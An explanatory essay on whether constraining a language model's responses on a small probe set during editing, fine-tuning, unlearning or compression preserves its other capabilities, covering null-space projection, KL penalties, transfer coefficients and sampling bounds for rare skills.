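# Does freezing a model's responses on a small probe set preserve its capabilities?

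## What it means to freeze responses on a probe set

Developers keep changing a language model after its initial training. They correct outdated facts, teach it new tasks, remove dangerous knowledge or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes can unintentionally damage other abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One common safeguard is to choose a sample of reference inputs, called the probe set, and make the changed model respond to them as the original did.

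Suppose a team has trained a model to draft insurance letters. The team runs a thousand reference prompts through the old and new versions, gets the same answers, and reports that the model's capabilities are preserved. That claim covers everything the model could do before, including things nobody on the team has ever asked of it, but the team checked only those prompts. How well the check supports the claim depends on what the team held fixed, how firmly, and where the prompts came from.

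### Weights, activations and outputs

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. There are often billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. When the model processes text, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by weight matrices and applies simple nonlinear functions to produce a new list. These intermediate lists are called activations, and they change with the prompt.

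When a model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), the activation vector that enters a weight matrix is called a key. The matrix W maps the key k to a value v = Wk. Researchers who edit facts treat one matrix in each layer as a kind of lookup table. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a key that encodes "the latest Olympic Game was held in" and a value that encodes "Paris". Adding a change Δ to the matrix leaves this association unchanged exactly when Δk = 0.

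After its last layer, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far one such distribution is from another. With p for the original model and q for the changed one, it is the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q). If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the changed model gives them 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.085. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The result depends on which model comes first. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) puts the original first, as above, which penalises the changed model for giving low probability to tokens to which the original gave high probability.

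Because of this weighting, the divergence can stay small even when a rare token becomes much less likely, which matters for rare knowledge. If a token's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, and the other tokens' probabilities rise proportionally to make up the difference, the divergence is only about 0.0014, a sixtieth of the figure above. Yet the gap would be easy to see in many thousands of answers drawn from both models.

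### What a method holds fixed, and how firmly

A method can freeze a layer's activations or the model's final outputs. Freezing activations is stricter. If a layer produces the same activations as before on some input, and nothing after it has changed, the final output must also be the same. But two models can produce the same output through different activations.

The other choice is between a hard constraint and a soft penalty. A hard constraint allows only those weight changes that leave responses on the probe set unaltered. A soft penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows as the responses drift, and so lets the model trade some drift for progress on the new task. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, set the two side by side for knowledge editing. The soft version looks for the Δ that minimises

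‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those of the facts to preserve. The first term pulls towards the edit and the second towards the old responses. The hard version requires ΔK₀ = 0 outright, and null-space projection achieves this by removing from the update every direction that the probe set's keys occupy.

Hard constraints nearly always act on activations, because a matrix's output is linear in its weights, which makes the permitted changes easy to compute. The model's final outputs depend on the weights in a much more complicated way. *Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) applies hard constraints to fine-tuning. It runs unlabelled inputs for one skill through the model, finds the main directions of the activations at each layer, and prevents most of the update from taking input from those directions. It deliberately leaves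 a narrow channel open so the skill can still change slightly.

Soft penalties can apply to activations or outputs. The unlearning method RMU, as *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes it, scrambles activations on the material to forget and penalises changes to activations on ordinary text. For unlearning methods that work on outputs, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) lists two standard options: ordinary training on the text to retain, or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on that text. Strictly speaking, only the KL penalty freezes responses, because ordinary training keeps the correct text likely but allows the model's other predictions to change.

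### Uses, sources and sizes

Different fields have their own names for the probe set.

- Knowledge editing rewrites chosen facts inside the weights while holding the keys and values of other facts in place.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a new task, and an anchor set guards the old ones.
- Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own scored attempts, often with a KL penalty that ties it to the starting model on the new task's prompts.
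- Unlearning removes chosen knowledge. Its retain set consists, in the description that *CURaTE* (2026) gives, of representative examples of the knowledge to keep.
- Pruning deletes weights, and a calibration set helps to determine which ones the model can spare.
- Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, and a calibration set shows what range the activations cover.

The last two are the loosest examples of freezing responses. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the calibration set guides the compression. Many compression methods, however, don't explicitly penalize changes in the final outputs.

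Probe sets vary widely in size. In reinforcement learning, *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried between 320 and 2,560 anchors, while *Retaining by Doing* (2025) used 100 examples only to measure drift. For unlearning, *RA$^2$* (2026) drew 500 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Use | Source of the probe set | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | Random facts from Wikipedia | 100,000 facts | Fang and colleagues |
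| Reinforcement learning | Public training data for five kinds of skill, or random tokens | 320 to 2,560 anchors | Kumar and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, drift measured only | Evaluation examples | 100 examples | *Retaining by Doing* |
| Unlearning | WikiText | 500 passages | *RA$^2$* |
| Unlearning | Retain sets for four benchmarks | 150 to 3,800 examples | *CURaTE* |
| Pruning and quantization | Web or Wikipedia text | 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens | He and colleagues |

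The last row amounts to about 262,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) gives this amount of text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, as the default in pruning.

One practical reason to keep a probe set small is that the usual scores stop improving much as it grows. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) removed half the weights of a small Llama model using calibration sets of different sizes, then measured perplexity on C4, where lower numbers mean better prediction of the text. Perplexity was 21.1 with 32 sequences, 19.5 with 128 and 19.1 with 256. *RA$^2$* cut its retain set from 500 passages to 25, showing each one more often to compensate, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.6 to 56.0. With 250 passages it was 52.9, so the scatter between runs is larger than any effect of size. These results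 support using small probe sets, but the scores are averages over common material, so a plateau could hide a loss in something that contributes little to the average.

### Where the idea came from

The methods come from work on continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) wanted to add categories to an image classifier whose original training data was no longer available. They ran the new task's images through the old network, recorded its outputs for the old categories, and penalised changes to those outputs during training. The new images thus served as the probe set. Li and Hoiem conceded that these might be a "poor sampling of the original task domain", and this reduced accuracy on the old task in their hardest cases. When a network trained on scenes learned to tell bird species apart, its accuracy on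 scenes fell by 3.8 points, compared with 8.4 points with no protection and 1.5 points when the network trained on old and new images together.

Later the same year, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, put the penalty on changes to the weights themselves. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and pulls it back towards its old value, more strongly for the important ones. To check these estimates, they took a network that played an Atari game and added noise only in directions marked as having no effect on its output. This noise did as much damage as noise spread over all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

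In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) returned to stored examples. They kept some from each earlier task and adjusted every training step so that, to a first approximation, it would not raise the loss on them. This is close to a hard constraint, except that responses may still improve. The approximation assumes that the stored examples represent the old tasks. Storing more of them raised average accuracy over twenty image tasks from 48.7% with 200 examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

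The direct forerunner of null-space projection is gradient projection memory (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021, *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*). After each task, the method runs a random sample of the task's training data through the network and finds the few directions that account for most of the activations at each layer. It stores those directions instead of the examples, and removes the part of every later update that lies along them.

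With all four methods, the old tasks were known and few, so a researcher could test each of them afterwards. The team with the insurance letters can't do this, because nobody has a complete list of such tasks for a large language model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and estimate a model's stored knowledge from Wikipedia because they can hardly access its full extent. Kumar and colleagues think an anchor set would have to span nearly all of the model's original training data to be sure of covering whatever ability turns out to be at risk, so they tried random tokens instead.

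### Five claims behind one phrase

"Capabilities are preserved" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one may say little about the next. In order of distance from what a team has checked, they are:

1. The changed model responds as the original did on the probes themselves. A hard constraint is built to secure this, and anyone can check it. But if the same probes served in training, agreement on them is what the training was for, and it is weak evidence of anything wider. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that an unlearning test which measured retention on the training examples made methods look better than a broader test did.

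2. It responds in the same way to new inputs from the same source. That source is the reference distribution, for instance Wikipedia text or the model's own generations. If the probes are a random sample from it, ordinary statistics can turn agreement on fresh samples into an estimate for the whole source, at least on average.

3. It responds in the same way to other kinds of input. Here the claim reaches held-out capabilities, skills that neither the probe set nor the new training data represents. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of a Llama model's weights with web text as the calibration set. The model kept 60.7% of its general ability, by their measure, and 0.4% of its ability to write code. Drift on one kind of input can still be informative about others. *RL's Razor* (2025) reported that KL divergence measured only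 on the new task predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the fit at an R² of 0.96, meaning that drift accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. The link looks real, but I would not expect the tighter figure to hold for an arbitrary model and task.

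4. It keeps its long-tail skills, those called on so rarely that a modest random sample is likely to miss them. Such a skill may even belong to the reference distribution. If one prompt in ten thousand needs it, the team's thousand prompts will probably contain no example, and a single example would barely move an average.

5. It keeps its latent knowledge: knowledge or skill that the model's ordinary outputs do not show but that further training, prompting or repeated sampling can bring out. A model that declines to discuss a topic may give the same refusal before and after a change, whether or not the knowledge behind the refusal has survived. For a team that wants to keep its model's abilities, this hides a possible loss. A team that set out to erase the knowledge has the opposite worry, because the refusal looks the same if the erasure failed.

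## What the algebra guarantees for inputs that were not sampled

A hard constraint on activations exactly preserves the model's responses to the probes. It also protects an unsampled input to the extent that the input's activations lie in the span of the probes' activations. Soft penalties give similar protection, but only approximately and only while the model stays close to the original.

### Projecting an update

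An update Δ to a weight matrix W satisfies the hard constraint if ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the probe set's keys. Training on a new fact or task rarely produces such an update, so null-space projection multiplies the update by a projector P, a square matrix that removes a vector's components along those keys. Fang and colleagues build P as follows.

1. Multiply K₀ by its transpose. With 100,000 facts K₀ has 100,000 columns, but K₀K₀ᵀ has only as many rows and columns as W has inputs, so it is much easier to handle.
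2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squares of the probe keys' components along it.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so no probe key has any component along these directions.
4. Place them side by side in a matrix U and set P = UUᵀ.

It follows that PK₀ = 0. Replacing Δ with ΔP gives

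(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

for any Δ whatever, so training can choose Δ purely to suit the new task. P depends only on the probes, which means a developer can compute it once and reuse it. Many training steps are as safe as one, because a sum of projected updates is itself a projected update. The developer must project the step that training actually takes, though. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can put back a direction that the projector had removed.

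### From one matrix to the whole model

Suppose the developer changes matrices in several layers and leaves everything else as it was. The developer projects each matrix's update with a projector built from the keys that reached that matrix in the original model, then runs one of the probes through both the original and the edited model.

Both models feed the same vectors into the first layer, because they share the table that turns tokens into vectors. If the activations entering some layer are the same in both models at every token, the unchanged parts of that layer compute the same results, so each key that reaches the changed matrix is a column of K₀. The constraint keeps the matrix's output for that key the same as before, so the activations entering the next layer are also the same. Repeating this step up to the last layer shows that both models give identical next-token distributions.

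This argument holds only if the constraint covers the keys of every token in the probe, because attention carries information from one token to another. Fang and colleagues describe a K₀ with one column per fact, which leaves out the other tokens in the same prompt, and a change at those tokens could still affect the answer. The argument also applies only to the recorded text. Each token the model generates produces new keys, so fixing a whole answer requires recording the keys of the original model's answer along with those of the prompt.

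### Inputs outside the sample

Take an input that nobody sampled, with key k at the first changed matrix. The output there changes by

(W + ΔP)k − Wk = ΔPk.

Any key k splits into a part inside the span of the probe keys (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part perpendicular to it. P removes the first part and keeps the second, so if k lies entirely inside the span, the output doesn't change, whatever Δ is. For instance, if the probe keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the outputs for (3, −2, 0) and every other key in that plane don't change either.

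A finite probe set thus protects infinitely many inputs at that matrix. This is the best theoretical argument for small probe sets, and it is strongest where a model's activations concentrate in a few directions. Gradient projection memory relies on this concentration when it stores only the main directions for each task.

If k has a perpendicular part, the output can change by up to the size of the update times the length of that part. An input's subject matter doesn't guarantee that its key has no such part. Of two questions about the same insurance policy, one could have a key with a perpendicular part and the other a key without one.

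In later layers the disturbance compounds. Once the first changed matrix gives a different output, the key at the next one is no longer k but some k′, and the output there changes by

W(k′ − k) + ΔPk′.

The first term carries the disturbance from earlier layers through the original weights, and the second adds the disturbance this layer introduces. The guarantee holds in full for an unsampled input only if its keys lie inside the span at every token in every changed layer.

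### A worked example

If three probes have keys (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1), then K₀K₀ᵀ is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0.01. None of its eigenvalues is zero, so the true projector is the zero matrix and blocks every update. But if the developer treats eigenvalues below 0.02 as zero, the third axis counts as free. In this example, W is the single row (1, 1, 1), and training adds the row (0, 0, 5), which the resulting projector leaves unchanged.

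| Input | Key | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probe | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second probe | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third probe | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Unsampled input | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.4 | 5.4 | 4 |

The unsampled key has length 1, the same as the second probe's, so it is not an extreme input. But its output moves eight times as far as the only probe output that changed.

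With a cut-off, the probes' squared changes still can't add up to more than the cut-off times the squared size of the update. Here that limit is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, and the actual total is 0.25. The cut-off doesn't limit the squared change for the unsampled input, which is 16.

### Exactness against room to learn

Each independent key, meaning one that is not a weighted sum of the others, removes one dimension from the input space on which an update can act. Once there are as many independent keys as the matrix has inputs, no dimensions are left. Large probe sets reach this point in practice. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) notes that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues, so an exact constraint would rule out every nonzero update.

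With few keys, the guarantee is exact but covers only a small part of the space. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 128 independent keys span about 3% of the dimensions, and a key pointing in a random direction has on average 3% of its squared length inside that span. Real keys should have more of theirs inside it because they crowd together, but how much more depends on the model and the input. In the worked example, dropping the third probe makes the guarantee exact for the other two, but the same update still moves the response to the unsampled input by 4.

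Work on continual learning, such as *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022), treats this as a balance between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). Practical methods make room for new learning by truncation, as the worked example did, but they choose the cut-off differently. Fang and colleagues use a fixed value of 0.01. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) sets it in proportion to the overall size of the activations. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) sets it at the sharpest bend in the sorted values, then adds a weighted identity matrix to the projector, which lets a fraction of every update through even along protected directions.

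The rule for choosing which directions to protect can decide whether a rare skill has any protection. In a set of 10,000 probe keys of length 1, 9,999 might point along one axis and one, from a rare skill, along a perpendicular axis. Summing the keys' outer products gives a matrix with eigenvalues 9,999 and 1, so a fixed cut-off of 0.02 protects both axes. If the software averages over the probes instead, the second eigenvalue falls to 0.0001 and the same cut-off leaves that axis unprotected. A rule that protects the directions making up 99% of the eigenvalue total also leaves it unprotected, even though the probe set included the rare skill.

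Lyu and colleagues, who edit facts one after another, prove that without truncation their projector removes exactly the span of all keys accumulated so far. With truncation, they show that the disturbance to an input in the span of earlier edits' keys is at most the size of the update times the size of the input times the distance between the truncated and ideal projectors. However, that distance reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as truncation frees a single direction that the keys occupy. For the third probe in the worked example, this product is 5 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the entire change. The bound doesn't apply to inputs outside the span.

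Small errors also add up over many edits, and Liu and colleagues measured leakage that grew with the number of edits. Their remedy keeps the truncated projector but restores the soft penalty it had replaced, which penalizes changes to the probe responses even along directions the projector allows.

Another way to leave more room for updates is to protect the model's final behaviour instead of its activations. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply the loss on reference data curves as the weights move, and steers updates into directions with little curvature. The paper proves that, for any one layer, every update allowed by the exact constraint on keys also lies in a direction of zero curvature. The converse can fail, because later layers may cancel a change in one layer's output. The curvature method therefore allows more updates, but it is not exact even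 on the probes, since curvature describes the loss only near the original weights.

### Soft penalties near the original model

Curvature also explains how soft penalties work. A penalty such as KL divergence is zero when the changed model agrees with the original and positive otherwise, so the original model sits at the bottom of a bowl, where the slope is zero. For a small weight change δ, here a list of the changes to all the weights, the penalty is approximately

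δᵀGδ

where the matrix G records how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. Mathematicians call such an expression a quadratic form.

For small changes, KL divergence is close to half the sum of (q − p)²/p over all tokens, where p is a token's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the changed one. The approximation improves as the change shrinks. In the earlier three-token example, the exact divergence is 0.085 and the approximation gives 0.104. If the probabilities move only half as far, the exact figure is 0.023 and the approximation gives 0.026.

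Kumar and colleagues use this to show that, to leading order, a KL penalty towards the original model is the same as the penalty that elastic weight consolidation is meant to estimate. Their own penalty, which compares the average embedding (the vector that represents a token) under the two models' predictions, has the same form but weights tokens differently. In practice, elastic weight consolidation computes the curvature once and reuses it, while the other two methods evaluate the changed model at each step.

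For a single matrix and squared error, the quadratic form is exact and G is K₀K₀ᵀ. With the keys from the worked example, the penalty on an update row (a, b, c) is 4a² + b² + 0.01c², so a move along the first axis is penalized 400 times as much as an equal move along the third. A soft penalty thus restricts by degrees the directions that a truncated projector either blocks or leaves free. The penalty is zero in directions where the probes have no component.

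### The transfer coefficient

Kumar and colleagues turn this picture into a theorem about held-out capabilities. Write G_A for the curvature of the loss on the anchor set and G_T for the curvature of the drift on a held-out capability. The transfer coefficient κ is the largest value of

δᵀG_Tδ / δᵀG_Aδ

over all the directions δ in which training moves. If the anchor loss at the end of training is at most ε, then the drift on the capability is at most κε, plus an error term that shrinks with the cube of the size of the weight change.

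If training can move in a direction that affects the capability but that the anchors do not register, κ is infinite. By the theorem, the drift along such a direction grows with the square of the distance moved, while the anchor loss grows no faster than the cube, so for small movements the anchor loss is much smaller than the drift.

Suppose training can move in just two directions. The anchors have curvature 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and the capability has curvature 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. The ratios of capability curvature to anchor curvature are 0.5 and 200, so κ is 200.

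| Weight change | Anchor loss | Drift on the capability | Largest possible change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 in the first direction | 0.0009 | 0.00045 | 1.5 points |
| 0.3 in the second direction | 0.0009 | 0.18 | 30 points |

A team monitoring the anchor loss would see the same number in both cases. If training never moved in the second direction, κ would be 0.5 and a small anchor loss would be very reassuring. If the anchors had zero curvature in the second direction, the team would see no loss. The last column comes from another part of the theorem. When the drift is a KL divergence over the original model's answers, the average score on those answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can't change by more than the square root of half the drift.

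The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The model's outputs vary smoothly with its weights near the original.
- The weight change lies within a known set of directions. Allowing every direction is always valid, but can make κ infinite.
- The weight change is small enough for the quadratic form to be accurate, a limit that Kumar and colleagues call the trust radius.
- The anchor loss ε is an average over the whole source of the anchors. Replacing it with the loss on a finite set requires a further argument about sampling.

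The third assumption failed early when Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles text and images. The weights left the trust radius within the first 120 of 600 steps, although the quadratic form stayed within about 7% of the true anchor loss. Their paper also gives a version of the theorem that replaces the trust radius with measured errors, but measuring one of those errors requires testing inputs from the held-out capability, and computing κ requires such inputs too. The theorem can therefore certify only skills that the team has thought of and can test after training.

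To check the theory, Kumar and colleagues built a network of 4,810 weights with ten known capabilities, small enough to compute every quantity. The coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the capabilities' eventual loss of accuracy when the researchers took the directions of weight movement from the finished training runs, and about 0.64 when they estimated the directions beforehand. During the first 100 steps, the simple bound κε always held with random anchors and held at 86% of the checks with curated ones. Later in training, the drift exceeded this bound by up to 12 times with curated anchors, although the version with measured errors held at every check.

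The damage could also be large when the coefficient was low. With random anchors, the coefficients were only about 2 to 4, but the worst-hit capability still lost 22 to 37 points of accuracy, depending on the strength of the penalty.

### Curated anchors, random anchors and neighbouring skills

If κ is what matters, a good anchor set covers every direction in which training might move. Its subject matter counts only through the directions it covers. In the worked example, the three probes have squared lengths of 4, 1 and 0.01, which add up to 5.01. For an unsampled key of length 1, κ is 0.25 along the first axis but 100 along the third. Spreading the same total evenly over the three axes would give every such key a κ of about 0.6, which is far below the previous worst case of 100 but 2.4 times the previous value along the first axis.

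Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that switching from curated anchors to random ones can raise κ for any capability by at most a fixed factor. This factor depends on the two anchor sets and the directions of training, and computing it requires no data from the capability. It is finite as long as the random anchors cover every direction in which training moves the model. Switching from random anchors to curated ones has no comparable limit. If the curated pool misses one of these directions, κ is infinite for any capability that depends on it, and drawing more anchors from the same pool doesn't help.

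Both effects appeared in a version of the small network where each skill occupied few directions and some skills overlapped strongly with the new task. With unlimited anchors, the worst κ for skills in the curated pool was 5.8 with curated anchors and 24.7 with random ones. For skills outside the pool, it was 88 with curated anchors and 9.4 with random ones. These results explain why anchors made of random tokens could work, and experiments on larger models have since tested them. The theory doesn't determine how strongly random tokens activate the deeper layers of a large model. If a skill uses features there that random tokens barely activate, its κ will be finite but very large.

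Anchors must also pass through every part of the model that training can change. Text anchors do not pass through a vision encoder, the part that processes images. If training alters the encoder, κ is infinite for any skill sensitive to the alteration. Freezing the encoder prevents this.

The case for random anchors does not cover skills close to the training task. Kumar and colleagues split the weight change into a part that alters behaviour on the new task and a part that doesn't. The second part comes from sources such as sampling noise and the optimiser, and anchors can suppress it without slowing learning of the new task, provided they don't also penalise directions needed for that task. Removing the first part would undo the learning.

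Suppose the new task requires changing two weights by amounts a and b that add up to 1, and an existing skill drifts by a² + 3b². Anchors that treat both weights alike lead to a = b = 0.5 and a drift of 1. Anchors that reflect how much each weight affects the existing skill lead to a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, with a drift of 0.75, which is the lowest any method can reach without learning less of the task.

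Kumar and colleagues point to such a conflict in their own tests. Training a model on arithmetic with redefined operators cut its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 25.5 to 13.8. The team with the insurance letters therefore has reason to add separate anchors for other kinds of letter, because these probably share directions with the new task.

### Constraining weights or activations alone

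So far the constraints have acted on weights or on responses, one at a time. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that neither is enough. They study how fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals of harmful requests. For one layer with weights W, input activations h and a simple nonlinear function f, they approximate the change in output as

f′(Wh) × (WΔh + ΔWh)

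where ΔW and Δh are the changes in weights and activations. Holding the weights still leaves the first term in the bracket. Holding the activations still leaves the second, and for an unseen input h′ it leaves ΔWh′, which nothing has constrained.

The first half of this argument treats Δh as independent of the weights, but for a given prompt, activations change only if some earlier weight has changed. Suppose two layers multiply by 1 and then by 3. If training changes the first multiplier to 2 and leaves the second alone, an input of 1 gives 6 instead of 3. The change in output comes from the first layer, which was unconstrained. If every changed layer satisfies an exact constraint, Δh is zero on the probes, and the weight constraint is sufficient for them. Holding the activations fixed at every layer, including the last, is also sufficient for the probes. The approximation also drops the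 product ΔWΔh by assuming small changes, although the argument later covers a large Δh.

The argument holds when a constraint covers only some layers, when truncation makes the constraint inexact, and for inputs outside the sample. In the last case, ΔWh′ is the same quantity as the ΔPk derived above, but without the projector.

Peng and colleagues respond by projecting weight updates away from the main directions of the keys of harmful prompts that the original model refused, and by penalising changes in selected internal features on a separate set of harmful prompts. In their experiments on four models, this combination gave the lowest rates of harmful answers among the defences they compared, so it may well close some of the gaps. But it doesn't extend the guarantee, because their bound requires a small ΔW and the projection limits only the direction of the weight change, not its size.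 A harmful prompt whose key lies partly outside the protected directions can still get a different response.

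## How much a finite sample can say about rare skills

Where the algebra gives no guarantee, a team can still draw new prompts from the reference distribution, run them through both models and count how many responses changed. With sampling theory, it can use that count to estimate how often responses change across the whole distribution, which the theorem about transfer coefficients did not cover. The estimate is good for common behaviour but weak for rare skills.

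### The rule of three

The test needs a yes-or-no definition of change. A response might count as changed when a right answer becomes wrong, or when the KL divergence on that prompt passes a threshold. Let p be the share of prompts in the reference distribution on which the response changed. If the team draws n prompts independently, each has probability 1 − p of showing no change, so the chance that all n show none is

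(1 − p)ⁿ.

With 95% confidence, the team can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. It also applies to the team with the insurance letters. If 1,000 new prompts show no change, the true rate of change could still be 0.3%, and any skill used less often than that could have been lost completely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed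 models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a 0.3% rate would mean three million changed responses daily.

The limit rises only moderately when a few responses change, to 4.7/n after one change and 6.3/n after two. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, warns against the common shortcut of using the average plus or minus two standard deviations. That interval has zero width when a test finds no errors, so a perfect score on just ten prompts would seem to show that the true error rate is exactly zero.

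The prompts must also be independent. A new sample the size of a typical calibration set contains about 262,000 tokens, but tokens from the same text are closely related, so the safe value of n is the number of sequences. That is 128, which gives a limit of 2.3%.

### The chance of missing a skill

If p is instead the share of prompts that need a particular skill, (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a random sample of n prompts contains none that need it.

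| Share of prompts that need the skill | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A sample of 100,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing a skill that one prompt in 100,000 needs. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 prompts.

A large model probably has many such skills. Suppose there are a thousand, and each applies to a different 1 in 100,000 prompts. A probe set of 100,000 prompts will contain no examples of about 368 of them. Freezing the model's responses to the probes protects these skills only to the extent that they share directions with the probes.

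A test on 100,000 new prompts can detect widespread damage among the thousand skills, even though it is too small to rule out the loss of any particular one. If an update has destroyed k of them, so that every response that needs them changes, the chance of seeing no change is about e⁻ᵏ, which is just below 5% at k = 3. Seeing no change therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, the loss of three or more of the thousand.

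Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful output, instead of only recording whether one appeared. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A team could try the same method with the amount of drift on each prompt. But the method assumes that the rarest cases continue the pattern in the sample, and Jones and colleagues caution that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. A lost skill with no example in the sample could easily fail to follow that pattern.

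### Imposed and observed agreement

The rule of three doesn't apply to the probes used as the constraint. It assumes that a damaged model has a chance p of revealing the damage on each prompt, but a hard constraint fixes the responses to the probes. The team would see no change on them whether p on other prompts was 0 or 90%, so this result doesn't rule out any value of p. A soft penalty also pushes the model to keep its responses to the probes, so agreement on them is weak evidence.

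Langford's general condition is that the developer must commit to a model without knowing the test examples. The team could draw 2,000 prompts, use 1,000 as the constraint, and leave the other 1,000 untouched until the model is final. Setting examples aside for testing is a serious drawback in ordinary machine learning, because they can't be used for training. It is much less of a drawback here, because the original model supplies the responses for comparison and nobody has to label the extra prompts.

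Held-out prompts provide weaker evidence when a team also uses them to choose between models. If the team trains 20 versions and releases one that showed no change on the held-out prompts, it has had 20 chances to get a lucky result. To correct for this, it can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the 20 versions. The limit becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n, which is 0.6% for 1,000 prompts.

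### Bounds that cover every possible update

The same correction can cover everything that training might have produced. Let H be the set of all possible updates and |H| the number of them. If an update has a true rate of change above ε, the chance that n randomly drawn probes show no change is at most e^(−εn). The chance that this happens for at least one such update in H is at most |H| times as large. Setting |H|e^(−εn) equal to a small risk δ and solving for ε gives

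ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n.

With δ = 0.05, this uniform bound holds with 95% confidence for whichever update training produces, even if the probes influenced that update, as they do when they serve as the constraint. This coverage requires the term ln|H|, which loosens the bound.

An update that takes B bits to write down is one of 2ᴮ possibilities, so ln|H| is about 0.693 × B. For an update of a million bits and 100,000 probes, the bound is (693,147 + 3)/100,000, or 693%. A rate of change can't exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes vacuous bounds largely to the very large number of parameters in modern models.

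A million bits is 125 kilobytes, which is small for a model update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer values by restricting the change in each matrix to the product of two thin matrices, but even its smallest version trains about 3 million values in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Much smaller updates can work. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only the coefficients used to combine fixed random matrices. With reinforcement learning, training 13 numbers (208 bits in total) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%, and this method needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

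Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this approach to obtain guarantees for a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a larger adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a small one of 3,984 numbers to imitate it and rounded each number to one of five values. The resulting updates took about 3,400 to 8,000 bits to encode. Their guarantees concern accuracy on the new task, but the same arithmetic applies to preserved responses. The table covers the case where 100,000 probes show no change.

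| Update | Size in bits | Upper limit on the rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Any update, tested on held-out probes | any | 0.003% |
| 13 numbers, as in Morris and colleagues | 208 | 0.15% |
| Mathematics adapter, as in Zhu and colleagues | 7,726 | 5.4% |
| The million-bit update above | 1,000,000 | 693% |
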